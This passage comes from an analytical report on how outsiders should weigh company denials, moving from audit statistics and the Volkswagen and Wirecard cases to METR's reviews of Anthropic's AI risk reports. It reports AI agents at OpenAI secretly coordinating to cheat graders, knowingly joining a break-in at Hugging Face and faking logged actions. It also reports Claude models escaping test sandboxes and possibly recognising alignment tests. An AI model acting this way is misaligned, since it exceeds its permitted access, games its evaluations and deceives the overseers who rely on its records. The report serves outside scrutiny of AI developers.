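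Hindsight probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they were. Once a company has restated its accounts, the rules treat the restatement as an indicator of weak controls, so nearly every company then concedes a weakness that may not have been detectable earlier. Rice and Weber also caution that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement.

Their figure leaves out how often companies with nothing wrong also get a clean report, so it gives only half of a likelihood ratio. A 2025 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) summarised a study that has both halves, in which Camélia Radu and Aline Segalin Zanella (2023) compared 53 companies that had restated their accounts with 53 that had not.

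| Auditor's opinion on controls | Companies that restated | Companies that did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 18 (34%) | 3 (6%) | 6.0 |
| Favourable | 35 (66%) | 50 (94%) | 0.70 |

A favourable opinion is weak evidence because almost every company gets one, including two-thirds of those with unreliable accounts. Serious restatements occurred at a rate of about 3% a year from 2005 to 2024, according to *Data Points* (2025) from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. Starting from 3%, a favourable opinion lowers the probability of a serious restatement to about 2%, and an adverse one raises it to about 16%, though the second figure depends on just three companies in the table. The GAO also cites the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, which concluded that reports of ineffective controls do not predict restatements, so an adverse opinion may be less informative than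 a ratio of 6 implies.

Some unscripted events, such as a change of auditor, are better evidence than the annual statement. The PCAOB found that almost 30% of serious restatements came within a year after the company changed its auditor, while 11% of companies change auditors in a given year. A change of auditor therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which raises the probability of a serious restatement from 3% to about 8%.

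Rice and Weber tried to separate companies that had missed a weakness from those that had found it and kept quiet. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report an existing weakness, as were large companies and those that paid their auditors more for services other than auditing. This suggests that incentives raise the chance of a false denial. Companies were more likely to report a weakness when the auditor put in more effort, or when the auditor or management had recently changed, which suggests that closer inspection makes a company more likely to know about its weaknesses. AI companies raise very large amounts of outside capital, so on this evidence they have a stronger reason than most companies to overlook or omit a problem.

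Penalties did not offset those incentives. In a later study with Biyu Wu, Rice and Weber examined 659 companies that restated between 2004 and 2010, of which 134 had warned of weak controls and 525 had not. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, the companies that had warned investors were about 6% more likely to face SEC action and 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action lawsuit, and their top managers were 15 to 26% more likely to leave. The pattern held even among companies with signs of deliberate misreporting.

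The researchers think the earlier warning made it hard for managers to claim ignorance. Companies that gave a warning may also have had worse problems, although the comparison controlled for the size and length of the error and for investors' reaction. If the researchers are right, a company was safer in practice if it had never found the weakness, even though the law formally punished false clean reports. Outsiders would have been wrong to assume that a legal duty would make the reports honest.

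Most clean reports are nevertheless true. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, studied smaller companies that do not need an auditor's opinion on their controls. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports their estimate that 9.3% of the companies claiming effective controls had ineffective ones, and that an auditor's opinion would cut this to 5.8%. This is consistent with Rice and Weber, who measured the share of companies with weaknesses that gave a clean report, whereas Ge and colleagues measured the share of clean reports that came from companies with weaknesses. Brendel and Ryans confused these two kinds of percentage with their 3%.

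The first outside examination tends to find the most problems. In fiscal 2021, 5.8% of all auditors' opinions on controls were adverse, compared with 28.4% for companies receiving their first such audit opinion, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022). These companies were often young and short of accounting staff, so some of the gap reflects worse controls and not just closer scrutiny. Smaller companies also report ineffective controls more often. In fiscal 2025, 37.3% of the smallest companies did so, compared with 3.8% of the largest, according to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*. Some of that gap may come from under-reporting, since Rice and Weber found large companies less willing to report the weaknesses they had.

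AI companies' scheduled risk ratings resemble these statements more than they resemble denials of short sellers' claims. If a "low" rating had the same likelihood ratio as an auditor's favourable opinion, it would move a 20% concern to about 15%. Auditors work from bank records and invoices, using standards developed over decades, while AI developers are still inventing their tests. An unaudited rating therefore probably deserves no more weight than an auditor's opinion.

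### Four denials compared

Individual cases can show which features help distinguish true denials from false ones, but not how often denials are true.

**Volkswagen, 2014–15.** In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in which some Volkswagen diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides than they had in laboratory tests. Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the laboratory test and reduced the pollution controls at all other times, letting the cars emit up to 40 times the US limit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, company employees spent more than 18 months giving regulators test results, data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. They also presented a software update as an emissions improvement when it made the cheating more precise.

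The regulators asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The Congressional Research Service put the number of affected vehicles worldwide at 11 million. In the plea agreement, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the company accepted the government's statement of facts as true.

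The scheme lasted nearly ten years, and outside measurements exposed it before any leak did. The earlier estimate, that a secret shared by a hundred people would probably leak, assumed that each person decides independently whether to talk. Colleagues who share the blame may all keep quiet for the same reason, so outsiders should not rely too heavily on the number of people who must have known.

**Wirecard, 2019–20.** From January 2019 the Financial Times reported evidence of false accounting at Wirecard, a German payments company. Wirecard rejected the reports, sued the newspaper and suggested it was working with short sellers. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, temporarily banned bets against the shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. In October 2019, after the newspaper published more documents, Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to do a special audit.

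KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify large parts of Wirecard's revenue because it had not received the documents it needed. Wirecard announced that the audit had found no incriminating evidence of manipulated accounts. This assurance was empty because the auditors had been unable to check. In June the company conceded that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

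In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing 17 unnamed sources, reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server circuit boards, and that Apple and Amazon had discovered them. Apple replied that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had not contacted the FBI about anything of the kind, and was under no gag order. Amazon denied the story just as firmly. Apple repeated its account in a letter to Congress, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, asked Bloomberg to retract the story.

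Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Both denials were about what the companies had found, so they could be true even if a hidden chip had gone undetected. But Bloomberg's central allegation was that the companies had found the chips and told the authorities, and both the companies and the FBI would almost certainly know whether that was true. The denials are therefore strong evidence against the story as Bloomberg told it, but weaker evidence that no such chip existed.

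**PepsiCo, 1993.** In June 1993 a couple in Washington state reported finding a syringe in a can of Diet Pepsi. Dozens of similar reports followed within days from across the United States. PepsiCo argued that its factories could not be the source. It released film of its canning lines, where machines turn the cans upside down, clean them, and then fill and seal them in about a second. It also circulated a shop's security recording of a customer putting a syringe into an opened can. PepsiCo worked with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and did not recall the product. The FDA found no evidence of tampering at the factories, and police arrested a number of people for making false reports.

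| | Volkswagen | Wirecard | Apple and Amazon | PepsiCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Detailed technical excuses | Broad rejection | Flat denial of each main claim | Explained why the factory couldn't be the source |
| Evidence offered | Its own test data | Little, and no proof of the cash | Descriptions of internal checks | Film of the canning process |
| Invitation to check | Regulators had to run their own tests | Hired KPMG but did not supply key documents | Written account to Congress | Worked with FDA investigators |
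| Treatment of the accuser | Offered other explanations for the results | Sued, and alleged collusion with short sellers | Asked for a retraction | Circulated video of one apparent hoax |
| Later evidence | Denial false | Denial false | Nothing public contradicts it | Denial true |

The false denials were as detailed as the true ones. Volkswagen's false explanations were as technical as PepsiCo's true ones, and Volkswagen offered more data. But the data came from the company, and regulators could not tell whether they were accurate until they measured the emissions themselves. Outsiders should give much more weight to whether someone else could repeat the test or inspect the object than to how much material the company provides.

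Wirecard's failure to prove that it had the money was more informative than its lawsuit. If €1.9 billion had been in bank accounts, the banks could easily have confirmed it directly to an auditor, so months without confirmation should have worried investors a great deal. Apple's lack of proof that it had never found a malicious chip was not suspicious, because it could not have supplied comparable proof.

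A company's attack on its accuser is weak evidence that its denial is false. The law firm Skadden (2023) tells companies facing short sellers that a categorical denial coupled only with an attack on the seller is typically ineffective, and recommends answering each point with evidence. But that advice is about persuading investors, and a guilty company can get the same advice. Innocent companies also get angry. Cook's demand for a retraction was unusual for Apple, and Wirecard's lawsuit was aggressive, but an outsider could not have used either to tell which denial was true.

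Official support for a denial also helps only if it comes from somebody who has checked the claim. The FDA had investigated the syringe reports when it backed PepsiCo. BaFin had not established that Wirecard's accounts were sound when it filed a complaint against the journalists for suspected market manipulation, but many investors took its intervention as a sign that the company was telling the truth. In the Apple case, the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies' statements, which is only slightly stronger than saying it had nothing to add.

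### Why remembered cases mislead

Two of these four denials were false, but that proportion depends on which cases were chosen and can't be used to estimate how often companies lie. A longer list of famous denials would not help much, because people are more likely to remember a denial that was exposed as a lie. The Volkswagen and Wirecard cases led to criminal charges, books and documentaries. When a denial is true, the story usually fades away, and PepsiCo's is remembered mainly as a lesson in public relations.

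Suppose companies issue 1,000 denials, of which 100 are false. Investigators expose half of the false ones, and people remember 80% of those exposed, or 40. People also remember 2% of the 900 true denials, or 18. About 69% of the remembered denials are then false, compared with 10% of all denials. Someone who judges from memory would therefore distrust denials far more than they should.

Counting only the lies that investigators have exposed produces the opposite error. In the same example, a researcher would find 50 false denials in 1,000 and report a rate of 5%, half the real rate, because the 50 undiscovered lies would be counted as true denials.

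Brendel and Ryans reduced the first problem by starting from the short sellers' reports, before anyone knew how each case would end. They could not remove the second, because the SEC never investigates some frauds. Researchers could do something similar for AI companies by recording each denial on the day it appears, with its exact wording and the concern it addresses, and later checking how every one held up, including the forgotten ones.

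## What outside reviewers add to a company's assurance

PepsiCo's denial became much easier to believe after the FDA investigated, and Wirecard's became harder to believe after KPMG could not verify its revenue. Since 2025 some AI companies have also let outsiders examine their claims. In an outside review, people the company does not employ examine its claim, with some access to internal evidence.

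An outside review can uncover a problem that the company missed, or make a false denial riskier for the company. Sometimes the company finds the problem itself while preparing its records, as Anthropic did with its fourth break-in. But if the reviewer only reads the company's account and agrees that it is reasonable, the review adds little to the company's evidence.

### Counting the same evidence twice

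Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies have a certain problem. All the companies are honest, but only half of those with the problem notice it. So 900 companies announce that they have no problem, and 100 of them are wrong. Each announcement has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers an outsider's estimate of the chance that the company has the problem from 20% to 11%.

A reviewer then examines each of the 900 companies and endorses the announcement unless the review turns up the problem.

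| What the reviewer does | Missed problems found | Concern after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the company's report | 10 of 100 | 90 of 890, 10% |
| Searches the same records with similar tools | 20 of 100 | 80 of 880, 9% |
| Gathers separate evidence | 50 of 100 | 50 of 850, 6% |

An outsider who treats the endorsement as a second announcement of equal strength will multiply by 0.5 again and get 6%. That is right only if the reviewer gathered separate evidence. If the reviewer only read the report, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, and multiplying by 0.5 again counts the company's evidence twice.

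The table depends on how often the reviewer finds problems that the company missed. Even a skilled reviewer can do badly at this if they study only the company's logs, because they won't find misbehaviour that the logs didn't record. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own exercise with Claude Mythos 5 and produced evidence that it could not have got from reading Anthropic's reports.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

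Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's claims that particular risks from its models were low or very low. METR agreed with the conclusion every time, but its access and reasons for agreeing varied widely.

| Published | What METR could use | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers, staff interviews | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed |
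| March 2026 | Unredacted report and other internal materials | The same for Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Non-public materials, some from an earlier review | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Only the internal version of the August risk report | Misalignment risk is low | Agreed as a best guess, with serious doubts about the methods |
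| November 2026 | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Risk from automated research is low, and the models are below the threshold | Agreed on the risk, but thought the models might have crossed the threshold |

Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developers' wishes, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The report argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

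METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the claim about unreliability and mostly accepted the other two. The reviewers' main objection was that the model might have learned not to write down misaligned reasoning, so tests that relied on its writing would find little. They thought this unlikely, and did not think such a limited model posed much danger even if it had.

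The review also improved Anthropic's knowledge of its own training. METR had asked the company to confirm a written list of assumptions, for instance that nobody had penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception. Anthropic first answered that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. METR asked for details instead of taking this on trust. Anthropic then looked further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

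METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers for lies. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, and arranged private interviews with staff who had not seen them, to see whether their accounts matched. This is a good design because colleagues who knew an answer was false could say so. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, so its report that it noticed no substantial inconsistencies is weak evidence.

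In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It worried that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected that there was more. METR (2026) drew on its own measurements of the model as well as Anthropic's material, so its endorsement did not rest entirely on the company's evidence. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record was public, so an outsider who had already taken it into account shouldn't count it again when updating on METR's verdict.

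METR's May 2026 review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Besides weaknesses in the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, as did the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field.

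METR's review was the harshest early judgement on the report, but it may have been the most useful endorsement as evidence about the risk, because METR reached the conclusion largely without relying on Anthropic's argument.

METR published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's report as first received and one that allowed for changes Anthropic planned to make. It recommended the first to readers. Seeing the original errors helps outsiders judge how far to trust a report that nobody has reviewed. METR noted that its verdict covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

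In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues described their review of the August misalignment rating as relatively lightweight, so their agreement belongs near the top row of the double-counting table. Their criticisms deserve more weight. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

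The reviewers agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that reason will also soon be out of date. A rating based on limited capabilities can't carry over to a stronger model, though one based on effective safeguards might.

The last review, from November 2026, was part of a much larger project. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

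They could also compare the public and private versions of the August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the public version as saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

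The public sentence was defensible as a statement of Anthropic's best estimate, but it misled people about how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Nobody without the private version could have known that.

METR estimated that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline, but would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. Its main analysis, which used a composite of many benchmark scores, gave 1.9, while other reasonable calculations gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. By the simplest arithmetic, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, slightly under the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

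These numbers therefore show that outsiders should not have treated "below the threshold" as settled, but not that Anthropic had crossed it in July, when it had the models that the August report covered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company had already crossed the threshold, based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the finding. Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in its share-sale filing that it had met the threshold.

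### The investigation at OpenAI

METR also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work on its premises for six days over three visits. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to solve as instructed. It had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They wanted to cheat, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, though OpenAI had built no such check. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Agents recognised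 that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. It said it started there because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the internal software service involved. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the exercises themselves had contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions did not cover the agents' behaviour in training since May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards or how it had responded.

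That is a sensible reason, but the review period began four days after OpenAI's agents had stopped editing the German wiki. Reuters revealed the wiki incident nine days after the review came out. The reviewers had come close to finding it, since they mention in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers had told them about improvised message boards going back to at least May. An outsider who took the review as a full account of what OpenAI's agents did that summer would have missed its most important limit, the period it covered.

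The reviewers also learned important things late. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI told them during the second that it had chosen these by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can show how agents carried out the attack but not what share of agents joined in, because it leaves out most of those that didn't. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, overlapping with the first set, of agents that had used the main message board. The reviewers revised their report substantially after each return visit. They had understood so little that until the third visit they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in the agents' project rather than an agent's name.

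If OpenAI had kept to the two days it first planned, outsiders would have received a report from the same people, with the same standing, but based on less than a quarter of the transcripts.

With the larger set, the reviewers could check how much they were missing. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the set held a little over 90% of the agents' activity after allowing for gaps. These figures measure coverage, the *c* of the search formula, and companies could publish similar ones for their own searches.

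The reviewers also could not question the main model, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, and had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. Agents had faked some of the recorded actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the fakes the reviewers noticed were small and obvious, but a good fake would be hard to notice. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had deleted messages from the board, but could not rule it out.

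The most awkward limitation was that the three reviewers had only six days to read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors the reviewers did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The reviewers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

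OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The reviewers had not seen it or agreed to check its claims, and OpenAI had drawn on their work in writing it. Where the two documents agree, outsiders should not treat the agreement as independent confirmation.

### What a redaction statement rules out

METR put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of its OpenAI review. It says that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is a negative disclosure from the reviewer rather than the company.

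METR's statement that OpenAI made no important redactions is strong evidence on that point. METR wrote the text and saw every cut, so it would almost certainly have known about an important one, and it had little to gain by hiding it. But a redaction removes something the reviewers had seen and wanted to publish, so the statement doesn't cover anything OpenAI never showed them. It also relies on METR's judgment of what was important, and METR's conclusions concerned only the seven agreed questions.

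OpenAI removed various quantities from the text, along with some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited METR to thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in METR's private report, and METR paraphrased others.

METR's assurances that redactions were minor are easier to believe because it has also disclosed severe ones. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carried almost the same reassurance as the OpenAI review. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main report of the November project, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

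Anthropic said it made the redactions because the evidence could help other developers to speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders can see the method behind the part of the November estimate that rests on benchmark scores, but the rest is expert testimony. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also slight evidence that the acceleration is real, because a company that had found no way to speed up its research would have had less to hide from rivals.

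### Reviewers who depend on the company's goodwill

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR refuses cash from the companies it assesses but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges regards as a form of payment. The OpenAI investigation used about $400,000 worth in six days.

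The reviewers spent the credits on the investigation, so the objection about money is weaker than it looks. The objection about goodwill is stronger, and METR has partly confirmed it. In a footnote to the OpenAI review, METR staff wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

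The double-counting example can show how such pressure might weaken a review. Suppose the reviewer who gathers separate evidence finds 50 of the 100 missed problems but reports only 30 for fear of losing access. An endorsement then lowers an outsider's concern to 8% (70 of 870) instead of 6%. The review loses much of its value even though nobody has written anything false.

METR's record provides some evidence of how much reviewers' dependence on companies for access affects their judgement. A reviewer controlled by a company would be unlikely to write, as METR has, that the company's risk report failed to support its conclusion, or that the company had probably understated how fast its research was going. Yet METR has never disagreed with Anthropic's overall verdict on a risk. That could be because the risks were low, or because a reviewer is most likely to lose access if it contradicts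 the overall verdict. Outsiders should give more weight to METR's criticisms than to its agreement, since wanting to keep a company's goodwill discourages criticism.

Formal independence would not remove the problem either. Company auditors must meet legal independence rules, and they still approved the accounts of most companies that later restated them.

The terms have improved since the objection appeared in September 2026. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no cuts and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A company with a veto may block critical reviews, and reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid being blocked. The veto does little harm to a favourable review that is published, because the company would have had no reason to block it.

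On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like that of employees. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the team's publications, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish. Outsiders therefore need to check which terms applied to a given review.

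In mid-November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms answer the objection about vetoes, but the company keeps other kinds of control. The wiki incident suggests that an agreed scope can hide more than redactions do, because a redaction statement covers only what reviewers saw. Delay matters because reviews are already slow. Anthropic published its August risk report on the 14th, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and METR's two reviews followed 67 and 83 days later, leaving the public with only the company's word in the meantime.

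Either company can still end the access, but both have announced the arrangements publicly, so outsiders could reasonably think a hidden problem more likely if a reviewer suddenly left. A company could avoid that suspicion by refusing particular requests instead, which outsiders would not see unless the reviewer disclosed it.

Having several reviewers helps only if they look at different things. If OpenAI's four assessors all study transcripts that OpenAI selected, a gap in the selection will mislead all of them, and their agreement will be worth little more than one endorsement. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If other people can rerun a reviewer's test, its value depends much less on the reviewer's personal ties.

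## A method for forecasters

A forecaster puts a probability on a claim, writes it down and later compares it with what happened. An outsider can do the same with a denial by working through eight steps in order.

1. Write the concern as a proposition with a date, and decide whose finding would settle it. Outsiders can usually check only what somebody publishes, so the proposition should be about a public finding by a certain day.
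2. Set a prior without the denial. Include the allegation, any facts the speaker has admitted, and how often similar problems have turned up elsewhere.
3. Work out what the words exclude. If the concern and every word of the statement could easily both be true, use a likelihood ratio close to 1, or above 1 if an innocent speaker would have said more, and go to step 7.
4. Estimate the chance of knowing, *k*, by multiplying coverage, detection and the chance that a finding reached the people who wrote the statement.
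5. Estimate the chance of a false denial, *f*, and also *s*, how often an organisation that believes it has nothing to hide would make the same statement. The company's replies to earlier allegations are the best guide to *s*.
6. Compute the ratio, (1 − *k*) + *k* × (*f* / *s*), and multiply the prior odds by it. Do this with low, middle and high values.
7. Add any outside review, but give credit only for problems that the reviewer could have found and the company could have missed.
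8. Set a date for rechecking, and score the forecast once the answer is public.

Step 1 requires one more number, because a concern can be true without anybody publishing the fact in time. Let *r* be the chance that a true concern comes to light by the deadline. Then:

forecast = probability of the concern after the denial × *r*

This ignores the small chance that somebody publishes a mistaken finding.

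For step 8, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The forecaster should not change the proposition after writing it down. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested AI language models as forecasters and found that recent news sometimes made them less accurate. Its explanations include anchoring on rumours and "definition drift", in which the meaning of the question shifts along the way. People's questions can drift too, for instance from whether Claude broke into another company to whether Anthropic is careless.

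### Starting ratios

A forecaster who knows little about a case can begin with a rough ratio for that type of statement. The values below are proposals based on judgement, and nobody has measured them for AI companies. A lower ratio means a more reassuring statement.

| Statement | Starting ratio | A 20% concern falls to | Lower the ratio if | Raise the ratio if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General denial, not under oath | 0.8 | 17% | The speaker would certainly know, and many insiders could contradict it | The company is about to raise money, or the wording is narrow |
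| "No evidence", search undescribed | 0.9 | 18% | The speaker has a record of checking before it speaks | Nobody had a reason to look |
| "No evidence", search described | 0.5 | 11% | The search caught problems that testers had planted | It skipped a type of record, or relied on a model's own account |
| Specific denial under legal liability | 0.4 | 9% | The speaker could not be mistaken about the fact | The law excuses sincere mistakes, and the speaker would have had to search |
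| Claim confirmed by a reviewer with access | 0.3, for claim and review together | 7% | The reviewer gathered separate evidence | The reviewer only read the company's report |

The best data on general denials come from companies that short sellers had accused. After a denial, the odds of enforcement fell by about half and the odds of delisting hardly changed. A likelihood ratio of 0.8 lies between those two results. Another default, from *Knowledge through social networks*, is to assume that a source with no track record is right about two-thirds of the time, whether it confirms or rejects a claim. A denial from such a source would have a likelihood ratio of 0.34/0.66, or about 0.52. That is too generous to an accused company, because it assumes that a guilty company would confess about two-thirds of the time.

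A single document can contain statements of different strengths. In August, METR said it had no evidence of its agents hacking third parties and mentioned an "initial scan" that it did not describe, so that statement deserves a ratio near 0.9. The same post reports that attackers stole a key to METR's AI model accounts in March and probed its systems in May. METR believed that the attackers had reached no sensitive information, and that statement deserves a noticeably lower ratio because it followed a thorough investigation with METR's security consultants.

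Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes a "no evidence" statement and partly describes the search behind it. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside the company's own sandbox, the software meant to seal a model off, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems it wasn't supposed to reach. An outsider can tell from this description that the finding doesn't cover the partner's test environment where the four known break-ins happened. The paper doesn't give the number of transcripts or a detection rate, so a ratio of about 0.6 seems fairer than 0.5.

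For statements made under legal liability, the evidence on internal controls supports a higher ratio. An auditor's favourable opinion has a ratio of about 0.70, because companies and auditors can sincerely miss a weakness. A ratio well below 0.4 is reasonable when the speaker can't be mistaken, as when Shell said it did not intend to bid for BP.

The ratio for a confirmed claim already includes the company's claim, so multiplying it by the ratio for the claim alone would count the claim twice. If the claim alone has a ratio of 0.5, the earlier example of 1,000 companies gives a combined ratio of 0.45 for a reviewer who only reads the company's report and 0.25 for one who gathers separate evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they are close to the first kind of reviewer.

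### Anthropic's statement of 30 July 2026

In July, Anthropic reported three break-ins in 141,006 test runs and blamed them mainly on an operational failure. Its statement can illustrate the steps. The forecast may use only what was public on 30 July.

The first concern is that there were further incidents. As a dated proposition, it is that by 31 December 2026 Anthropic or an outside investigator will have reported at least one more case from before 30 July in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems during one of Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests.

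The words "Anthropic's own" exclude tests run by other organisations. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute published its report on Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in the institute's exercise on 4 August. A proposition about any cybersecurity test of Claude would therefore probably have come true within five days, but that would not have been evidence about whether Anthropic's search was complete.

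The prior should reflect the three incidents Anthropic admitted, but not its implied claim that there were no others. All three came from one partner's environments, and neither company had noticed the open internet connection. The same fault could easily have affected other runs, so a prior of 50% that there were others seems reasonable.

Anthropic described the 141,006 runs as those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, which implies nearly complete coverage, but it did not explain how it searched them. It found all three incidents within a day of starting. The earliest dated from April, although Anthropic had run cybersecurity tests since February 2025. Perhaps earlier models had never got out, or the search was weaker on older records. The middle estimate assumes 80% coverage and 75% detection, which gives a 60% chance that Anthropic would know of an incident if one had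 occurred. The statement came straight from the review, so an incident Anthropic found would almost certainly have been reported.

A false denial looked unlikely. Anthropic had volunteered three incidents, though neither of the two victims it could reach had noticed anything, and it planned to give METR all the transcripts. A company that knew of no other incidents would almost certainly have reported three, so *s* is close to 1.

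| Further incidents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of knowing, *k* | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| Chance of a false denial relative to *s* | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Probability after the statement | 7% | 32% | 62% |
| Chance of a public report by 31 December, *r* | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Forecast | 3% | 19% | 50% |

The low column uses the most reassuring value for every input and the high column uses the least reassuring, so the true value is unlikely to be at either end.

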